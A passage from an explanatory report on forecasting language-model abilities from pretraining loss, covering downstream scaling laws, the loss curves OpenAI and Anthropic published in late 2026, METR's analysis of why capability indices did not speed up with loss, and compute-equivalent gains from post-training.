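where *L* is the loss on general web text and ε, *k* and γ are constants fitted to the data. They used it to predict the results of models with 6.9 billion weights from experiments that took 20 times less compute. The table shows how far the predicted error rates were from the real ones, as a percentage of the real ones, for models trained on three collections of web text. HellaSwag asks which sentence best continues a short description.

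| Training data | HellaSwag | ARC Easy | Average over 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 79.6% | 29.0% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 25.7% | 5.2% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 82.0% | 26.1% | 2.94% |

The average across tasks is much easier to predict than performance on a single task, because forecasts that are too low for some tasks offset forecasts that are too high for others. A developer could use the predicted average to judge whether a larger model would be better overall, but not whether it would be good at any particular task. The forecast also depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. When the researchers left out their 1.4-billion-weight model, the error for RedPajama's average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

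### Skipping the loss

Because errors in the predicted loss carry over into the predicted score, some researchers predict scores directly from compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models at Apple, with up to 17 billion weights, and fitted

−ln *Q* = *A* ÷ *C*<sup>α</sup>,

where *Q* is accuracy, adjusted so that guessing scores zero, and *C* is compute. *A* and α are different for each benchmark. Suppose α has a value such that ten times as much compute halves −ln *Q*. A model that starts at 10% would then rise to 32%, 56%, 75% and 87% with successive tenfold increases. This is also an S-shaped curve, but it needs only one fit.

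They fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs and used it to predict the results of larger runs. The predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points across twelve benchmarks. The error was largest on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, at 5.6 points. The direct method also gave better predictions than the two-step method on the same models.

However, the largest model they predicted had only 6.7 times the compute of the largest one they fitted, a far smaller jump than Meta's, and they kept the ratio of tokens to weights fixed in this experiment. Also, when a forecast from the direct formula fails, a developer can't tell whether the model learned less than expected or learned as much as expected but did badly on the test.

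### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice tests usually count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The result therefore depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

| Probability of the correct option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Loss on the correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.92 | Right |
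| 0.40 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.92 | Wrong |

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how closely results on individual questions followed compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Only 40% of the questions exceeded that threshold when the measure was the correct answer's share of the probability given to the listed options. Accuracy followed compute even less closely.

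Better models often give more probability to the wrong options as well as the correct one. When asked which gas plants absorb from the air, a weak model may spread its probability over thousands of words. A better model has learned that the answer is a gas, so it raises the probability of both "carbon dioxide" and "oxygen". It answers correctly if "carbon dioxide" ends up more probable than "oxygen".

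Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these changes don't cancel out over a whole test, and suggest also predicting the probability of every wrong option. But they calculated their correlations for single questions, and Meta's forecast for ARC Challenge shows that a test's overall score can still be predictable.

Developers often need to know only which of two training datasets is better, which is easier than predicting a score. *DataDecide* (2025) reports that comparing models with 150 million weights identified the better dataset for models with 1 billion weights about 80% of the time. None of eight scaling-law methods improved on these simple comparisons for the same compute. Scoring the small models by their probabilities, instead of by the number of right answers, raised the success rate above 80% on several benchmarks with 0.01% of the larger models' compute.

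### How many tasks improve predictably?

Gadre and colleagues took the 17 tasks in their average from a set of 46, choosing tasks on which at least one small model scored 10 points or more above guessing. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined all 46 and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

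The 39% figure probably understates how many tasks are predictable in principle. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted a task as predictable only if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so they counted an S-shaped curve as a sudden jump. Many of the tasks may also have been too hard for the models, the largest of which had 6.9 billion weights. A task can show no trend because every model is still on the flat part of the curve. But a forecaster who has only those models can't know in advance which tasks will start to improve.

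The relationship between loss and score on a task can also vary between experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell irregularly in one group's experiments but improved smoothly in another's. The two groups used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in one set of experiments but not in the other, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses to show one.

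### Equal loss and unequal ability

A model's loss per token depends on how it divides text into tokens. Llama 3's tokens cover an average of 3.94 characters of English, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. If a model predicted text equally well with both, switching from Llama 2's tokens to Llama 3's would raise its loss per token from, say, 2.00 to 2.49, only because each token contains more text to predict. Researchers can remove this difference by measuring loss in bits per byte, since the number of bytes in a text is the same for every model.

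Two models can have the same loss on one kind of text and different losses on another. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-model company Magic, compares base models on text that Magic kept out of its own training data. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had almost the same loss on private computer code, at 0.202 and 0.203 bits per byte. On worked solutions to mathematics problems, DeepSeek's loss was 0.678 and Nemotron's was 0.619. Magic estimates that its training method needed 21 times less compute than DeepSeek's to reach the same loss on mathematics papers, and 127 times less on the worked solutions. Another model, Kimi K3, wrote those solutions, so a base model may do well on them partly because its training data contained similar text.

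A low average can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose a model has to copy a string of 999 zeros followed by a one. It gives each zero a probability of 0.9999 but gives the final one a probability of only 0.01, so it writes another zero and gets the copy wrong. Its average loss is still only

(999 × 0.0001 + 4.605) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.005.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that such failures must exist for a broad class of Transformers that always choose the most probable token. If one of these models can copy arbitrarily long strings of some pattern with high confidence, it will copy some other long strings wrongly, even though its average loss on them is almost as low. They saw the same tendency in Google's Gemma 3 4B with a string of zeros that ended in a one.

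They also show that the more accurate of two models can have the higher loss. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, is right a fraction *a* of the time, and always gives its chosen answer a probability *c*. Its average loss is

*L* = −*a* ln *c* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *c*).

| Model | Accuracy | Probability of its chosen answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
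| Overconfident | 85% | 0.99 | 0.70 |

The overconfident model is right more often, but its loss on each mistake is 4.6, compared with 1.6 for the cautious model. The overconfident model would need to be right 89% of the time to match the cautious model's loss. Choosing the model with the lower loss would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one. In experiments on a small task, Veličković and colleagues found that this happened mainly when the test data differed from the training data.

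The proof doesn't show how often perplexity picks the wrong model in practice. It is most relevant when two models have similar losses but differ in confidence. A large fall in loss between a small model and a much larger one of the same kind is still good evidence of improvement.

### What happens when the training data changes

Loss is most useful for comparing models that learned from the same data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs on the Line* that the choice of pretraining data largely determines how a model's loss relates to its performance on tasks. Model size, tokenizer and even major differences in design generally mattered little. Lourie, Cho and colleagues use the working assumption that models trained on the same data have equal abilities if they have equal perplexity. Allen-Zhu's comparison of Transformers with other designs showed that this isn't always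 true.

When models are trained on different data, researchers need at least to measure their loss on the same text. Otherwise, a model trained only on weather bulletins could get a low loss on new weather bulletins and look better than a model trained on a wide range of text. But the choice of text can also favour one model. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama by their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage. At a given loss, the RedPajama models scored higher when the researchers measured loss on web text, but the C4 models scored higher when they measured it on computer code.

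Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, faced this problem when measuring six years of progress. They trained small models that combined published model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by their loss on a fixed text, because the models had learned from different data. The 2019 dataset, for example, consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, so a test text made of similar pages would have favoured models trained on that dataset.

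They found that, at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs of training, improvements in data since 2019 had the same effect as up to 12.0 times more compute, and improvements in model design had the same effect as up to 3.7 times more. If most of the progress comes from better data, a comparison that can't account for changes in data will misjudge most of it.

But benchmarks are an imperfect replacement. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) trained models of three sizes on four datasets and found that they scored higher on benchmarks whose words were more common in their training data. Some of the newer datasets that Patel and Han describe come from filters that select text likely to improve performance, so part of the twelvefold gain may come from data that more closely resembles the benchmarks. Patel and Han also warn that selecting data carefully may matter less for large models, which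 have room to learn from almost everything.

### What these formulas leave out

All these formulas describe models before post-training, and post-training can change a model's score a great deal without changing its pretraining loss. Wang and colleagues nearly doubled Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500 just by fixing the first two tokens of its answers, which left its pretraining loss the same. A formula that predicts scores from loss would therefore give the same prediction for both scores.

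Lower loss doesn't always lead to a better finished model either, as Springer and colleagues found with OLMo-1B. Gadre and colleagues list the effect of post-training among the questions they left open.

Training that prepares a model for a particular kind of test can also distort the link between loss and score. *Training on the Test Task* (2024) found that newer models did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, probably because they had become better at handling its question format and hadn't just memorised its questions. After a correction for this kind of practice, the newer models were only modestly better than older ones. A curve fitted to the older models would have underestimated the newer ones' scores, but treating those scores as a measure of general ability would have overestimated the improvement.

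To predict a finished model, it may help to forecast how often its base model will succeed when given many attempts, since reinforcement learning has to start from those successes. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to pass@*k* on programming problems:

ln(−ln *Q*) = *a* + *b* ln *C* + *c* ln *k* + *d* ln *C* ln *k*,

where *Q* is now pass@*k*, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are constants fitted to the data. The last term allows extra attempts to help more when the model has had more training, which is what they observed. On HumanEval, they fitted the formula to smaller runs with up to 32 attempts, and its predictions for the remaining results were wrong by an average of 2.8 percentage points.

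Such a forecast could help a developer choose problems that the base model will solve often enough for reinforcement learning to begin. How much the model then improves depends on the training problems, the grader and the amount of compute used for reinforcement learning, and the formula includes none of these.

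## What the loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic show

Outsiders had no access to pretraining losses for the leading commercial models until November 2026, when OpenAI published its loss curves. Anthropic published its own twelve days later. In both sets, some models have almost the same pretraining loss but very different abilities after post-training.

### OpenAI's losses

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on 22 November, partly to persuade laboratories to agree on limits based on loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. The approximate values below for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). The other values come from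 *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

| Model | Released | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.1 |
| Internal model | Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 |

Loss is an average per token, so the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 adds up over a passage. If both models divided text into the same tokens, the probability GPT-6.2 Astra gives a typical 100-token passage would be about 3 million (*e*<sup>15</sup>) times as high as the probability GPT-4 gives it.

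Nearly all of that fall in loss happened in 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. It concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

OpenAI also reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects more transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. But nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when the figures came out. Reinforcement learning probably also contributed to the mathematical results, so we can infer little from the loss of 0.76 alone about what a model at 0.70 will do.

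### Anthropic's losses

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's losses. 机器之心 lists the following values, along with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 dates Fable 5.2's release to September, but Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, is from November, and the table uses the November date.

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
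|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 | 130 to 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
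| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Claude 1's loss of 0.313, for example, is less than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's, even though Claude 1 is a far weaker model. Units alone can make a large difference. If a token averages 3.5 bytes, a loss of 0.90 per token in natural logarithms equals 0.37 bits per byte.

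The annual fall in loss also depends on the units. It is fairer to compare the factor by which each company's rate changed, since converting units multiplies the earlier and later rates by the same number.

Anthropic's released models show at most a modest acceleration in the decline of loss, although 机器之心 describes the loss as dropping steeply in 2026. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, loss fell by 0.063 in 37 months, or about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell by 0.013, which is about 0.022 a year using the November release date and 0.031 using the September one. Loss fell faster across the internal models, from 0.238 to 0.225, or 0.052 a year. That is two and a half times the rate before Mythos Preview, but it is based on only three models over three months.

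Mixing internal and released models would exaggerate the acceleration. The internal model from August already had about the same loss as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released later. A line that starts with released models and ends with internal ones therefore looks steeper partly because only its later points leave out the delay before release.

The losses also don't show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs. Raschka would like OpenAI's chart to plot loss against training compute instead of dates. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs to train. That is at most 2.6 times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so much of Anthropic's lower loss probably came from better data and methods. Kaplan also credits algorithmic progress with most of the growth in capability.

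### How a capability index works

To compare these losses with what the finished models can do, researchers need a measure of ability that covers several years. A single benchmark won't work for long, because early models score near zero on a hard test and later ones score near 100% on an easy test. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale.

A simple way to build such an index is to assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

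score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*s* × (*C* − *D*))),

where *s* sets how sharply the score rises. A program then looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results together. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable scores if other models connect the tests they took. With *s* = 0.1, two invented benchmarks would give these results.

| Capability | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 140 | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 170 |
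|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 2% |
| 140 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 73% | 12% |
| 160 | 88% | 27% |
| 170 | 95% | 50% |

The first benchmark separates the weaker models well and the second separates the stronger ones. However, the step from 130 to 140 on the index equals the step from 160 to 170 only by the formula's definition, so a straight line on the index doesn't prove that ability grew at a constant rate.

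The scores are also uncertain by several points. One Epoch AI table gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0, with a confidence interval of 149.0 to 157.0. AECI also uses a different scale. Lee reports that Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 on AECI and 164 on Epoch's index. Anthropic tested Claude models with its best internal settings but OpenAI's models with public ones, so AECI may overstate Claude's scores relative to OpenAI's. Comparing models from the same company avoids most of this problem.

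### Equal loss and different scores

Kaplan compares losses with AECI scores for seven models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's text | Loss on Anthropic's text | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 0.279 | 140 |

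OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, which it had not done with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Those last two models therefore give a rough idea of how much a lower loss is worth without that training. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher, so

10 ÷ 0.028 ≈ 357 points per unit of loss.

o3's loss was 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's. At 357 points per unit of loss, that difference predicts a gain of 0.7 points, but o3 gained 22. The same rate predicts no gain for o1, which gained 15.5.

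Two models are a very weak basis for estimating a slope. GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o, and better post-training in that time may account for some of its 10-point lead over GPT-4o. The scores are also uncertain. If each were off by up to 4 points, the true gap could be from 2 to 18 points, which would put the predicted gain for o3 between 0.1 and 1.3.

From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141 and AECI rose from 149 to 176.4, or 194 points per unit of loss. The slope from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 would have predicted a rise of 50 points, nearly twice the actual one. That slope predicts far too little improvement for o3 and far too much for the models after it.

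Even so, no plausible slope can explain o3's gain. If a 0.002 fall in loss had produced its 22 points, the slope would be 11,000 points per unit of loss, and GPT-4.5 would have gained about 300 points over GPT-4o. Nearly all of o3's gain must have come from something pretraining loss doesn't measure. The obvious candidate is reinforcement learning, together with the long reasoning it trained.

The Sonnet results support the same conclusion, though less strongly. The 3-point gain from 3.5 to 3.6 is within the usual margin of error for such an index, and the 7-point gain from 3.6 to 3.7 is not far outside it.

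We can't tell from any of these scores whether reinforcement learning drew out abilities the base models already had or gave them new ones. OpenAI could investigate this by sampling thousands of answers from GPT-4o's base model to the problems that only o1 and o3 solve, as Yue and colleagues did with open models.

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's capabilities but no upper limit. The lack of an upper limit is well supported, since models with a loss of about 0.90 have capability scores ranging from 127 to 149. The lower limit depends on competent post-training. GPT-4's base model did far worse than the finished version in METR's early agent tests, although both have the same pretraining loss.

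Loss is better at ranking models from the same company and year. For the seven Claude models from June to November 2026 with both figures, the ranking by loss matches the ranking by AECI, except that Opus 5.5 and the August internal model swap places. But the later models also had newer post-training, so the match doesn't show how much of the gain in AECI came from lower loss.

### A break in the loss but not in the indices

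Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses, excluding the unreleased internal model, and estimated from the data where the lines meet. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the fall from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken six and a half years.

The figure of seven is quite uncertain. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article from the Swedish news site Techkoll, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The ratio is sensitive to the earlier rate because that rate is a small denominator. With the later rate at 0.156, an earlier rate of 0.039 gives a ratio of four, and an earlier rate of 0.016 gives almost ten.

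METR found no matching break in ECI or in its own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI). This is surprising if loss measures something that matters for ability. It also isn't enough to say that the index has an arbitrary scale. Suppose a model's index score, *I*, depended only on its loss, *L*, through some smooth curve *f*. The index would then change over time at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *f*′(*L*) × d*L*/d*t*.

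Loss itself doesn't jump at the break, so *f*′(*L*) is the same just before and just after it. If loss starts to fall seven times as fast, the index must start to rise seven times as fast, whatever the shape of the curve.

Errors of a few points couldn't hide such a break. Even at the lower slope of 194 points per unit, the faster fall in loss would add 26 points a year to OpenAI's scores, or about 20 points between February and November. Unless the loss figures are misleading, something other than pretraining loss must therefore affect the index, and its contribution must have changed at around the same time.

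### Using output tokens well

On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that this other factor might be how well models use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll. A model that reasons for 20,000 tokens can check its work and try several approaches, but only if it has learned to do so. Benchmark scores can then rise while pretraining loss hardly changes, because ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly.

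Pretraining loss doesn't measure this skill because the model predicts each token of a fixed text without first writing out any reasoning. OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

The METR researchers add that the balance between the two factors has varied over time across OpenAI's models. These invented numbers show how such changes could keep an index rising steadily.

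| Period | Points a year from better prediction | Points a year from better use of output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| After February 2026 | 14 | 2 | 16 |

This explanation requires a coincidence in which gains from using output slow just as gains from prediction speed up. That could happen if a lab moved researchers and compute from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training's share of compute kept growing through 2026. Gains from reinforcement learning may still have slowed if the easiest ones came first.

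Some evidence suggests that better prediction shows up most directly when a model has to answer at once. 机器之心 reports, citing Kaplan's article, that OpenAI found its models could do more tasks without any chain of thought as their loss fell. Epoch AI's analysis of the earlier acceleration, when reasoning models arrived, points in a similar direction. Progress sped up on three of its four measures, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on such a restricted setting.

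METR proposed this as a possible explanation in a research note, which gets less review than its reports. Researchers could test it by giving OpenAI's models the same benchmarks with almost no room to reason. If the explanation is right, those scores should start to rise faster in early 2026, even though the ordinary index doesn't.

### Reinforcement learning at different times

A late 2026 comment by nostalgebraist, the pseudonymous writer of *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), gives a related account of one index, ECI, and predates the loss curves. The best ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024. When nostalgebraist separated the companies, only OpenAI had sped up at that point. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025.

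OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have sped up once, by about a factor of two, with Anthropic's speedup coming later. This is different from the whole industry doubling its pace twice, which would make progress four times as fast as at the start. Some people attribute Anthropic's speedup to coding agents that help with AI research, but nostalgebraist thinks it may just be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got earlier. Anthropic was already improving a little faster than OpenAI before its speedup, so it is now the faster of the two.

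The scores of o1 and o3 support this for OpenAI, since both models improved greatly while loss stayed flat. The evidence for Anthropic is less clear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, well before the late-2025 change, also scored higher at an unchanged loss. But the gain was small, and Anthropic may have greatly increased its reinforcement learning later. nostalgebraist also describes the data as sparse and noisy.

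If this account is right, OpenAI's index sped up in 2024 for reasons unrelated to pretraining, so we shouldn't expect the index and the loss to change pace at the same time. But the account doesn't explain why the index didn't speed up again when the loss fell much faster in 2026. It also can't explain the faster fall itself, since pretraining comes before reinforcement learning.

### Delayed progress

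In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes that the fall happened because OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and improvements had piled up without reaching a finished model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports that Brockman also called GPT-5.5 the result of a two-year research effort.

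On this view, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research and then used computing power it already had for several larger runs. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is long enough for even the largest training runs, since outsiders usually estimate that these take three to four months. gw isn't certain that this is what happened, but considers it the leading explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

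The long flat stretch in OpenAI's losses fits this well. So does Anthropic's curve, which kept falling through the same years and whose decline sped up less in 2026. When METR updated its analysis with Anthropic's figures, it similarly wrote that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that OpenAI's flatter start may explain part of the difference.

However, thezvi notes that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released more than a year earlier. Two years of research had therefore only matched the older model's loss. Most of the fall in loss came in the following months, so gw's account depends heavily on the larger runs after Spud.

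If progress was only delayed, the average over the whole period is a better measure of OpenAI's pace than the rate since February. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.23 in four years, or 0.057 a year. That is more than twice the slow rate in METR's fit but only slightly more than a third of the fast rate.

### A measurement artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. A small sample of code could favour some models by chance, for example if many of its files are in a style that newer training data covers better.

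thezvi also raises a concern about tokens. OpenAI changed how its models divide text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokens cover 5% more code each. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be about 0.96 in the new tokens, and the improvement to GPT-4o would be 0.05, where the published figures show less than 0.01. Loss would then have fallen faster before 2026 than it seems to have done, by roughly 0.036 a year, and the later rate would be about four times the earlier one. The acceleration would be smaller, but it would still be there.

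The choice of code as the test text could matter more. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from working out how much code to include in the training data. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, loss on its codebase could fall quickly while the models' ability in other subjects improved at the usual rate. That would explain why the loss trend broke while the indices showed no break. But GPT-6 Astra was stronger in mathematics than in software engineering on Epoch's index, which isn't what we would expect if the main change was more code.

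OpenAI could check for these problems by measuring the same 13 models on a large amount of recent prose as well as code, and reporting the results in bits per byte.

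## Forecasting when pretraining and post-training both improve

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, so nobody could have used it to forecast o3's large gain over GPT-4o. A forecast of a finished model has to account for both how good the base model will be and how much post-training will add.

A forecaster who leaves out either pretraining or post-training may not notice the mistake for years. Suppose that over two years, better base models add 15 points to an index and better post-training adds 10. One forecaster counts only the 15 points from base models, and another credits base models with all 25. Both know whether base models will keep improving, and they forecast the next two years as follows.

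| Next two years | Actual rise | Forecast that ignores post-training | Forecast that credits base models with everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both improve as before | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| Only base models improve | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Only post-training improves | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A forecast that attributes all progress to better base models is perfect until the balance between pretraining and post-training improvements changes. OpenAI's models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were close to the case in the bottom row, because their loss hardly changed.

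Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* deals with part of the problem by giving two forecasts for each of three agent benchmarks. The low forecast is for a plain agent that uses no extra computation when it runs, and the high one is for an agent whose tools and prompts developers have optimised. Both start from a model's expected rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Since that rating already reflects post-training, the forecasts separate the effect of the agent's setup from that of the model, but do not separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

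### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put both inputs on one scale. They convert an improvement made after pretraining into the extra pretraining compute that would have had the same effect. Take a model trained with compute *C*, add the improvement and measure the new score. Then estimate *C*′, the compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach that score. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is

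CEG = *C*′ ÷ *C*.

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. On those tests, the tools therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. On general question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with only about 7 times its compute, so the evidence there only shows that the tools helped more than a 7-fold increase would have.

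Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5, and some were above 20. The fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, but some methods needed much more compute for each answer.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
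| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT's post-training | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

The conversion can easily mislead, as the figure for InstructGPT shows. If ten times as much pretraining compute adds *g* points to a score, an improvement of *d* points has a CEG of 10<sup>*d*/*g*</sup>. A 10-point improvement therefore has a CEG of 10 when *g* is 10, but 10,000 when *g* is 2.5. An enormous CEG may mean only that scores on that task rise very slowly with pretraining compute.

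We also can't safely multiply these factors together or apply them to larger models. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and measured each gain at one model size. They left open how the gains change with compute and how they add up when developers combine several methods, and a forecast depends on both.

### Two earlier forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, included gains from post-training in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read forecast. He expected larger training runs to add about half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year, and better algorithms to add another half. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing the limits that keep a capable model from being useful, such as having no tools or no chance to think before answering. He thought these changes together would turn chatbots into something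 like remote co-workers by about 2027.

Long reasoning and agents arrived soon, as Aschenbrenner expected. He also expected base models to improve steadily alongside the unhobbling, but OpenAI's loss barely fell until 2026. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year would have raised that to about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> three years later, yet most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10<sup>26</sup>. The AI co-worker he expected has only partly arrived, judging by the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's tests of AI on its own work. Aschenbrenner gave no annual rate for unhobbling, so we can't tell whether it came faster or slower than he expected.

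Epoch AI had tried to forecast from loss alone a year earlier. In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu asked how low a model's loss must fall before a judge can't distinguish its writing from a person's over a whole task, such as writing a scientific paper. A judge who knew the exact probabilities would gain an average of *L* − *E* nats of evidence per token of human text, where *L* is the model's loss and *E* is the loss of a perfect predictor. Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 takes ln 99, or about 4.6 nats. For DeepMind's Chinchilla, *L* − *E* was about 0.15 by the corrected scaling law, so the judge would need about 4.6 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 31 tokens.

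To pass for human over 10,000 tokens, a model would need a gap of 0.00046, which by the same scaling law would take roughly 10<sup>14</sup> times Chinchilla's compute. But if a real judge needs 50 times as much text as a perfect one, the estimate drops to about 33,000 times Chinchilla's compute, so this guess about judges changes the forecast by a factor of nearly three billion.

Barnett and Besiroglu treated their result as an upper bound, because a model can do a job well without writing exactly as a person would. The later gains of o1 and o3 support that caution, since they are consistent with an upper bound, but a forecast based on loss alone would have missed them.

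### Forecasting the return to reinforcement learning

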